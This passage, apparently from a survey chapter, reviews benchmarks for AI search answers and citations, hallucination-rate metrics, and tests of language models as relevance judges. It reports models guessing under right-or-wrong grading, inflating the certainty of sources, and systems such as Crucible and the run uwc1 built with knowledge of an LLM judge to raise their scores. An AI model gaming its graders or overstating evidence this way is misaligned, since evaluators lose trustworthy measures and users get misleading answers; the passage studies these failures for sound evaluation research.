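For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a mistake, because with that penalty answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above two-thirds. TREC's confidence-weighted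 score used only the order of a system's answers, whereas this rule also tests when the system declines to answer.

The penalty can change which system scores highest. The next table shows four models' results on FACTS Search with the penalty applied, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 48.4 | −22.4 |
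| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 38.1 | −41.1 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 17.4 | −98.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 22.2 | 8.0 | 45.8 | −2.2 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it comes second at t = 0.75 and first at t = 0.9, where a system that declined every question would beat all four. The test isn't quite fair, because nobody told the models about the penalty, and they might have declined more often if they had known. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold. Evaluators could then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

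### Objections to the scoring rule

Search can reduce a model's need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that searches sometimes fail, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when they do. The table supports this, since all four models could search and each gave wrong answers to at least 8% of the questions.

It is also unclear who should choose *t*. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but argue that a stated threshold is at least fair, because the model can adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, the best strategy depends on guessing what the evaluator wants.

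Evaluators disagree more about where the rule should apply. Kalai and colleagues want to add it to mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in software. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, agrees that models should never make up facts but says that attempts that might not work are useful in tasks such as writing code. The case for a penalty is stronger for search answers than for code, because a programmer can run the code and see that it fails, while a reader who asks for a date usually has no such test.

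The rule also treats a date that is wrong by a day the same as one that is wrong by a century, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 29 May". Kalai and colleagues concede these limitations but consider three categories better than two. Under the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, a hedged answer likewise counts as correct if it commits to the right candidate and incorrect if it commits to the wrong one, whether or not the hedge was justified.

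The argument is perhaps weakest on the link between tests and training. The mathematics proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much this grading has shaped the models that companies build. Companies that face much the same leaderboards have produced models that differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that other training decisions matter a great deal.

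### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Much of the evidence for those differences comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

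The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5, where the penalty is 1 point, although the prompt doesn't include the threshold. When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this mostly a theoretical problem, since no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

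They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it answered wrongly on 30 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. But only 30% of all its responses were wrong, and 37.5% of the answers it attempted (30 out of 80). A news report could truthfully use any of these three figures.

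The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the same model learns the answers to the 20 questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. It makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 100%.

These are some of the rates that Artificial Analysis published in autumn 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
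| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The 59% comes from a November post by the firm, and the 50% and 11% date from late October. Both 4% rates are on the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. If the two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon come from the same version of the test, the effort setting alone nearly triples its rate.

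LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on that page, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. The difference between those two figures means that about 12% of its responses were wrong, out of the 21% that weren't fully correct. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A reader who saw only the hallucination rates might conclude that the most accurate model in the test was one of the least reliable.

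The hallucination rate also affects the firm's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth 10 points out of 100 and the absence of hallucination is worth 5. A model with Fable's results of 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 others gets 7.90 + 5 × 9/21, or 10.04 points. If it learned the answer to one question it used to decline, it would get 8.00 + 5 × 8/20, or 10.00. A very accurate model can therefore lose points by knowing more. Kalai and colleagues warn about a similar incentive problem in the opposite direction.

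None of these rates measures how models perform with search. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no tools or documents, and the firm's methodology table appears to list the current version as tool-free too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore reflects what the model does when its memory fails on difficult specialist questions, not how often ChatGPT's search answers are false.

A model's tendency to guess may still carry over from memory to search. The FACTS suite has a separate test of memory, so the same formula can be applied to results with and without search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate is about 56% from memory and 26% with search, and Gemini 3 Pro's is about 94% and 73%. Claude was the more cautious model in both tests, though the size of the drop means little because the tests use different questions.

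Other organisations use the same term for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% at first and as 2% later that day. A few days afterwards, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model at maximum effort. Both companies found a large improvement on earlier models, but Artificial Analysis's figure is more than twenty times OpenAI's 2%.

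### Comparison with retrieval practice

Unlike TREC's topics, the questions in these benchmarks don't come from someone who wants the answer and will judge the results. One FACTS question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which is easy to grade but which people are unlikely to search for. Requiring every question to have one answer also excludes most of what people ask search engines, such as how to get rid of weeds in a lawn.

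The makers of these benchmarks remove the disagreement between assessors that retrieval researchers measure. FACTS dropped any question that one of its three raters objected to. That rule would have excluded the query about types of dysarthria, which two careful assessors understood differently. The scores therefore depend less on the judge than TREC's do, but only for questions on which the judges already agreed.

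The graders also don't check the cited page. In FACTS Search, the judge model receives only the question, the response and the key. A response that gives the right date for the ascent of Everest gets full credit even if it cites the travel blog with the wrong date. A correct response that the model wrote from memory after a useless search gets full credit too. This grading is equivalent to TREC's old lenient score, which could be well above the strict one. BrowseComp-Plus is an exception, because its evidence judgments let evaluators check citations as well.

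Systems that search the live web may also find the test itself online, a problem that TREC's fixed collections mostly avoided. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes several forms of this leakage. A search may return pages whose addresses contain the benchmark's name or a question's number. It may also return the question's exact wording, the article the question was written from or, in the worst case, the answer itself. Finding the original article is hard to call cheating, because a good search engine ought to find the Wikipedia page that a question comes from. But when a system copies from a published answer key, its score doesn't measure how it would handle a question that isn't on any benchmark.

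Keeping some questions secret helps detect leakage. Cheng and colleagues hold back 994 of the FACTS Search questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so the models don't seem to have memorised the public ones. But those models apparently had no search tool, and a model that could look up the public questions might do much better on them.

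## Benchmarks that check answers against their sources

Benchmarks with an answer key check whether an answer is right but not whether its citations support it. Other benchmarks compare each statement with its source and mostly don't check whether the statement is true. They can therefore score long answers, for which nobody could write a complete key.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduces a common starting point, a standard for human judges called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement meets the standard if the system provides a source and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]."

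In the main example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. A reader would accept that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions his age. The test therefore allows some reasoning, and judges can differ about how much. If a source gives the lengths of three films, a reader checking a statement about the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy must add them up and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

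The test also needs a statement that makes sense on its own, but a system in a conversation might write only "he was 25 years old". Judges therefore first decide whether they can tell what the sentence means in context, and then apply the test to its full meaning.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth and source quality to other measures, so the travel blog's wrong date for Everest would pass.

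### How ALCE automated the test

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human reader with a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, meaning the second must be true if the first is. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three existing sets. Systems answer them from fixed collections of 100-word passages, and each sentence of an answer can cite up to three passages.

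To compute citation recall, a program joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses the model to check whether the combined text entails the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if so, and 0 if not or if it has no citation. Citation precision is more lenient than the plain share of citations that support their statement. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the other cited passages together still do.

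Suppose a sentence gives the names of the climbers and the date, and cites one passage with only the names and another with only the date. The two passages together entail the sentence, and neither does so alone, so ALCE gives it a recall and precision of 1. The same sentence gets only partial credit in TREC's RAG track and none in RAGTIME. But if the first passage has both the names and the date, ALCE counts the second as irrelevant, even though a reader might welcome the confirmation of the date. *ALiiCE* (2024) criticises this and proposes checking citations against smaller claims instead of whole sentences.

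In 2023, about half of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations lacked complete support. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer another set of questions from memory, and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. ChatGPT gave almost as many of the correct short answers this way as when it wrote from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. A support check could therefore catch many citations added afterwards, but only because the passages matched poorly, and it would catch fewer if a better tool chose the passages.

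### One answer, eight scores

Most newer evaluations use a general language model as the judge. They split the answer into atomic claims, fetch the cited pages from the live web, label each claim and calculate a rate from the labels.

Each step involves choices that change the rate. Here is a four-sentence answer about Everest, with made-up pages.

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the judge finds there | Atomic claims |
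|---|---|---|---|
| "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed Everest on 29 May 1953." | Travel blog | Both names, but the date 2 June | 3 |
| "The news reached London on the morning of the coronation." | Newspaper archive | Nothing, because the page won't load | 1 |
| "Hillary was 33 at the time." | Mountaineering society; biography | The date of the climb on one page, Hillary's date of birth on the other | 1 |
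| "John Hunt led the expedition, which approached through Nepal." | Mountaineering society | Both facts | 2 |

The next table shows the share of this answer that its citations support under different rules, with a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Failed page counts against the answer | Failed page left out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, one page at a time | 1/4 (25%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Whole sentences, pages read together | 2/4 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
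| Atomic claims, one page at a time | 4/7 (57%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| Atomic claims, pages read together | 5/7 (71%) | 5/6 (83%) |

Splitting raises this answer's score because the first sentence is mostly right, but it would lower the score of an answer that packed all its errors into one long sentence. The score also depends on how the claims are split. If "Hillary and Tenzing" counts as one claim instead of two, the highest score drops from 83% to 80%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same machine-written biographies, and the share of supported claims varied by method.

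Splitting claims into parts does not necessarily make the judge more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it barely changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied the cost by two to four. A claim in that test passed only if all its parts did, so splitting did not change the number of items in the final rate. Whether to split claims seems to matter more for what the rate counts than for the judge's accuracy.

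There is no obviously right way to treat a cited page that fails to load. Readers can't verify a claim if the link is dead, which is a reason to count it against the answer. But the website may block automated visitors and still open normally for a person. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its judge not to treat a failed page as a contradiction and includes a separate label for insufficient material. It also allows several pieces of evidence to support a claim jointly.

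Models used as judges also make errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight models had F-scores of only 0.65 to 0.75 when deciding whether sources supported claims in deliberately difficult cases.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding puts the source in the prompt, which avoids the problem of pages that fail to load. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts written by people, about half of them kept private. Each contains a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and the longest has about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

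In the original version, three language models judged each response. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, a response with five claims would pass 90% of the time and one with twenty claims only 67%.

A system could pass a check for source support by writing very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might write only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that statement, but it doesn't answer the question. The three judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three decide that it doesn't. This rule lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

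Jacovi and colleagues used judge models from three companies because models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses. GPT-4o was also a stricter judge than Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the public prompts, before evasive responses were removed, it scored the nine tested models an average of about 16 points lower. Yet the two judges disagreed on the order of only one of the 36 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.94). OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69% with one judge and 50% with the other, but came last with both.

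The second version keeps the prompts but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In results Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% even though it led the FACTS test of search, so a model that is better at finding answers can be worse at keeping to a document.

### Citations in long research reports

Research agents search many times and write reports that can contain a hundred or more citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model pairs each statement in a report with its cited web address and removes duplicates. A tool fetches the page, and the model judges whether the page supports the statement. The benchmark measures citation accuracy (the share of pairs with support) and the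 average number of supported citations per report.

Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 81% citation accuracy and 111 supported citations per report, while Perplexity's had 90% accuracy and 31 supported citations. That works out to roughly 25 unsupported citations in each Google report and three in each Perplexity report, so Google's agent gives readers more evidence but also more to check.

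This method checks each page separately, so a statement that needs support from two pages can fail both checks. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises this objection and adds that redundant or low-value sources can inflate the citation count. Scores also depend on the prompts. When *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used prompts with stricter demands for evidence, citation accuracy fell for most systems.

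A more recent test, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), checks separately whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. The researchers ran 14 models on 130 queries, some of them from DeepResearch Bench. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
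|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranked second of the 14 models for relevance and tenth for support. Its links nearly always led to a working page on the right subject, but the page contained the claim less than half the time.

These support rates are much lower than those in DeepResearch Bench, but the models, judges and units of evaluation differ, so the gap doesn't mean that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. Onweller and colleagues' program checks each sentence separately, and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the model meant the citation only for the last sentence, the earlier ones are likely to fail the check.

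Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on a model's tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed relevant. They suggest that the models lose track of which source contained which fact. That is plausible, but reports based on two calls probably make fewer and simpler claims, which would also be easier to support.

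Other systems rarely tie their claims to sources. For this reason, *DREAM* (2026) gave Smolagents Open Deep Research only about 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, even though its factuality score was the highest of three open-source agents. *ResearcherBench* (2025) separately measures the share of cited claims that their sources support and how much of the report has citations.

### What a perfect support score allows

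A system can get a perfect support score without writing a good answer, most easily by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top retrieved passage as its answer and cited that passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, and the problem showed up only in its fluency score, which was measured separately. A version that copied just the first two sentences had low correctness because it covered too little.

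A system can also leave out contrary evidence undetected, because the judge reads only the cited pages. Another model may have written those pages. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared answers based on research papers with answers based on a wiki that a language model had compiled from those papers. Citations to the wiki could be checked only against the wiki's text, so an error that the model introduced while compiling it would count as support for any answer that repeated the error.

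Some evaluations also check claims against evidence beyond the cited source. In *CompareDR*, a judge decides separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge is instructed not to excuse a bad citation because other sources support the claim. *DeepFact* (2026) checks claims in reports by searching for new evidence. But *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

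### When "may" becomes "does"

A claim can also match its source in everything except certainty. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a source reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer that cites it drops the "may". The AIS test should reject this answer because the source is less certain. In practice, a judge may see the same subject and finding and accept it.

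Wang and colleagues built ForceBench to test whether judges notice when a claim is stronger than its cited passage supports. It has 198 pairs of claims, and each pair shares one cited passage. The first claim is as strong as the passage allows, and the second is slightly too strong. Some of the stronger claims remove a hedge. Others present a link as a cause, a result for one group as a general rule, an old fact as current, or a range as an exact number. Two people independently reviewed every candidate pair, and others then resolved their disagreements.

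A judge passes if it gives the stronger claim a lower score. When asked an ordinary question about support, four language models failed on 47.2% of the pairs. A method that only counts shared words failed on 32.8%. When asked explicitly whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, the models failed on 24.5%.

Equal scores count as failures, so a judge can fail a pair by rejecting both claims, without accepting the exaggerated one. Wang and colleagues also picked passages where such exaggeration was possible, so 47.2% is not an estimate of how often judges miss it in ordinary answers. But the gap between the two prompts shows that a support score can depend heavily on whether the prompt tells the judge to consider certainty.

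*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models change a source's certainty when they rewrite it. Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

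Even when models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, 38% to 64% of their versions differed from the original in certainty. When they rewrote findings in newspaper style, 44% to 75% did. Changes were less common in the medical sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although two of the five were roughly balanced on the scientific sentences.

The size of these rates is uncertain because people don't agree well about certainty. Agreement among 129 human annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the annotators' average judgment more closely than a typical annotator did, which makes it a reasonable but imprecise substitute for them.

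When the models were told to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the share of newspaper-style rewrites that misstated the source's certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty then became about equally common, so an average across all the rewrites would look almost unbiased despite the remaining errors.

None of these tasks involved search or citations. The one closest to a search answer used 500 whole academic abstracts. In that task, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues had not validated that part of the method against human judgments, and they call the results initial evidence.

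Unnecessary hedging, the opposite error, is harder for a support check to catch. If a source establishes that a drug works, it also supports the sentence "the drug may work", so a system could hedge every statement and keep a perfect score. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a qualification can correct an overclaim, keep a real limitation, or add a doubt that isn't in the source. To tell these apart, a benchmark has to compare how certain the source and the answer are, as Belem and colleagues do, as well as check whether the source supports the answer.

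### Comparison with relevance judging

Whether a page supports a claim is a narrower question than whether it is relevant to a query. An assessor can judge support from the claim and the page alone, but judging relevance requires imagining what someone with a particular query wants.

Support judgments, like other judgments of written answers, are hard to reuse. Onweller and colleagues checked 2,159 links for GPT-5.4 alone, and a new run of the same model would need new judgments.

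FACTS Grounding can reuse its documents and requests, but automatic judges must score every new response. These benchmarks depend on such judges, so their scores are comparable only while the judges stay the same. A model's score from the first version of FACTS Grounding can't be compared with another model's score from the second, even though both models answered the same prompts.

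## Tests of language models as judges

Language models do much of the judging in TREC's RAG track and nearly all of it in benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding. Researchers have tested these LLM judges most thoroughly on an older task, deciding whether a document is relevant to a query, because TREC has human judgments to compare them with. LLM judges usually rank search systems in nearly the same order as people do. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to replace people, especially now that many search systems use the same models as the judges.

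### The case for LLM judges

The most obvious advantage of using language models as judges is their low cost. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that human judging of about 86,000 documents for TREC-8 took more than 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly 17 cents per document. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had several models label 4,222 passages. This cost $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4, less than a cent per passage for either model. The passages were shorter than TREC's documents, but that explains only part of the difference.

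Search system rankings based on automatic labels are also close to those based on human labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of automatic labels for 4,423 query-passage pairs from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track and used each set to rank the participating systems. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was between 0.83 and 0.95, although agreement with humans on individual labels was poor. The table shows four of the sets.

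| Label set | Method | Kappa with human labels | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| willia-umbrela1 | GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 | Llama 3 8B with a similar prompt | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| prophet-setting2 | Llama 3 8B trained on older TREC judgments | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| TREMA-nuggets | Small models that check passages for key facts | 0.06 | 0.87 |

The last method's labels for individual passages barely matched people's, but it still ranked most pairs of systems correctly. The NIST set had a kappa of zero for separating the top grade from the rest, presumably because the model never used that grade. Many of the disagreements cancel out across queries, as they did with Voorhees's human assessors, so a high tau is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

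Human labels contain careless mistakes too. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) describe a NIST assessor who gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". The LLM judge had rejected the passage. Another assessor rejected a passage that described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him, while the model matched the clues to him. Alaofi and colleagues add that people may become stricter after they see a better document, whereas a model can label each passage separately.

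### Soboroff's case against them

Soboroff argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both involve predicting which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers could use it as the search engine. A test that treats the model's labels as the truth only measures how closely other systems resemble that model.

The judge therefore limits the quality that a test can measure. Suppose pages A, B, C and D would help a reader, but an LLM judge misses D and wrongly accepts E. A search engine that returns A, B, C and D has made no mistakes, but its precision by the judge's labels is 3/4. An engine that returns A, B, C and E makes the same mistake as the judge and scores 4/4. Soboroff expects a new model to be marked down in this way each time it improves on the one that wrote the labels.

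Human labels also cap the performance that an evaluation can measure, as Soboroff accepts. But Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that search systems exist to serve people, so only people can set the standard for usefulness. This argument is weaker for citations, because whether a page contains a date does not depend on what the reader wants. Human and model judges also differ in a practical way, both in judging relevance and in checking citations, because a developer can build the judge's model into a search system but can't build in a NIST assessor.

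Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model could write the labels if it had information that the tested systems lacked, such as human judgments on the same queries. It might also look for an assessor's mistakes, but it should not simply suggest a different label, because people tend to trust computers too much.

### Dividing the work between people and models

There are many options between fully human and fully automatic judging. Faggioli and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum with four levels.

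| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | People make every judgment, perhaps with simple aids such as highlighted search terms |
| AI assistance | People judge documents with the help of a model's summaries, or people and models each take the subtasks they do best |
| Human verification | A model proposes a label for a person to accept or reject, or two models each propose one and a person chooses |
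| Full automation | Models make every judgment |

Faggioli and colleagues also tried full automation, using GPT-3.5 to rejudge runs from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. Clarke and Dietz give the resulting tau as 0.86. Faggioli and colleagues still advised against abandoning human judgment, partly because nobody knew what biases the models might have. People who only verify a model's labels might also miss these biases.

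### UMBRELA at TREC

UMBRELA (UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor) is an open-source version of an LLM judge that Microsoft developed for Bing. Its prompt gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and descriptions of four grades, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The model has to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. It then gives a single grade without an explanation.

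*UMBRELA* (2024) reports significant correlations with human assessments on the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023, but GPT-4o might have been trained on those assessments. Upadhyay and colleagues avoided this problem by testing UMBRELA on TREC's 2024 RAG track, whose queries were new. They compared rankings of 77 retrieval runs from 19 teams, based on relevance judgments that involved different amounts of human work. The table gives the tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' ranking, both with each run's scores averaged over all queries and for single queries.

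| What the assessors saw | Queries | Tau, averaged scores | Tau, single queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the pooled passages | 27 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Only the passages UMBRELA had not rejected | 29 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| The same, with UMBRELA's grades | 30 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace human judgments for ranking runs. It is much less reliable with few queries. When they drew random samples of nine from the 27 queries, tau averaged 0.77. With a single query, tau was 0.55, which means that more than a fifth of the pairs of runs were in the wrong order.

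They also found no obvious benefit from combining people and models, although filtering cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. That finding is tentative because each method used different queries. Agreement on single queries was higher when assessors saw UMBRELA's grades, possibly because the assessors deferred to those grades. No query had two independent human assessors, so the study can't establish whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than UMBRELA did.

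The scores differed more than the rankings. On the 27 queries that people judged without a model's help, UMBRELA graded about two-thirds of the passages as at least related to the query, while NIST's assessors graded only about half that way. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor considered the passage irrelevant.

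### What happens when systems use the judge's own signals

Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They point out that very weak systems raise tau, because any judge can tell them apart from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau between UMBRELA and the assessors was only 0.51, so UMBRELA put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

They then simulated circularity, where a system uses the same model that will judge it. They sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, kept the original order among passages with equal grades, and scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's labels and human labels.

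| Systems compared | Tau for the original results | Tau after sorting by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not given | −0.40 |

For the best 60 systems, tau fell from about 0.85 to 0.63, which raises the share of pairs of systems in the wrong order from about 8% to 18%. The usual summary gives a fall from 0.89 to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten, but the 0.89 covers all 75 systems and the 0.63 only the best 60. Among the top 20, circularity made only a small difference because agreement was already poor.

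The effect on scores was larger. After the sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Because the human scores were close together and came from only 27 queries, a second group of people might also have ranked these twelve systems differently. The negative tau for the top five is especially unreliable because it covers just ten pairs. The gap between the UMBRELA and human scores is much less likely to be due to chance.

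The simulation is an extreme case, since every system used exactly the labels that would later score it. But the sorting also improved results by human standards, so honest developers have a good reason to do something similar. In the actual track, a team that included Clarke used an LLM judge to sort the organisers' baseline run, which raised it from ninth place to fourth under human assessment. The team also submitted a run, uwc1, designed to exploit automatic judging. It came fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human ones.

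### Errors that models share

Using several LLM judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Faggioli and colleagues suspect that they often make the same ones, because many models learn from similar collections of web text. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fröbe and others that found high agreement among models. When GPT-4o and NIST's assessors disagreed in the TREC support study, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the assessors. Clarke and Dietz cite a study in which LLM judges clearly favoured search systems that used language models.

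Models may not always agree with each other more than with people. When Keller and colleagues gave four models only the queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track, agreement among the models was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, had a kappa of 0.41 with the human labels. The two statistics are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how much models agree with each other depends on the models and the task.

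Models share a tendency to give too much weight to the words of the query. Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages wrongly labelled relevant often contained the query words, so they tested whether the words alone were responsible. They made passages by inserting a query into 100 words drawn at random from a standard collection of English text, then asked models to grade their relevance. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made this error much less often, so newer models may also be less prone to it.

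Inserting the query into real but irrelevant passages fooled the models more often, though GPT-4 mostly gave these passages the lowest grade that counts as relevant. Most of the larger models were not fooled by an opening sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer.

The basic prompt produced judgments that agreed well with people's, but it was also among the easiest to fool, so agreement statistics did not reveal the problem. This matters for live web search because website owners have a reason to fill pages with likely search terms.

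### Crucible and what developers can learn about a judge

*Insider Knowledge* tests how much a system can gain if its developers know an LLM judge's prompts or the nuggets in its answer key. The study's system, Crucible, writes its own list of questions that a report should answer, finds sentences in the retrieved documents that answer them, and assembles those sentences into a report with citations. In the main experiment, Crucible and the judge, Auto-ARGUE, both use Llama 3.3 70B.

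The test has 19 requests for reports based on news in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. People had written the nuggets without any help from a language model. The researchers then gave Crucible two kinds of inside information:

- *The judge's prompts.* Crucible checked each sentence and citation with them before submission and deleted the failures. Citation support rose by 18% to 20% relative to the basic version.
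- *The nuggets.* Crucible used the judge's list instead of writing its own. The share of nuggets it covered rose by 44% to 59%.

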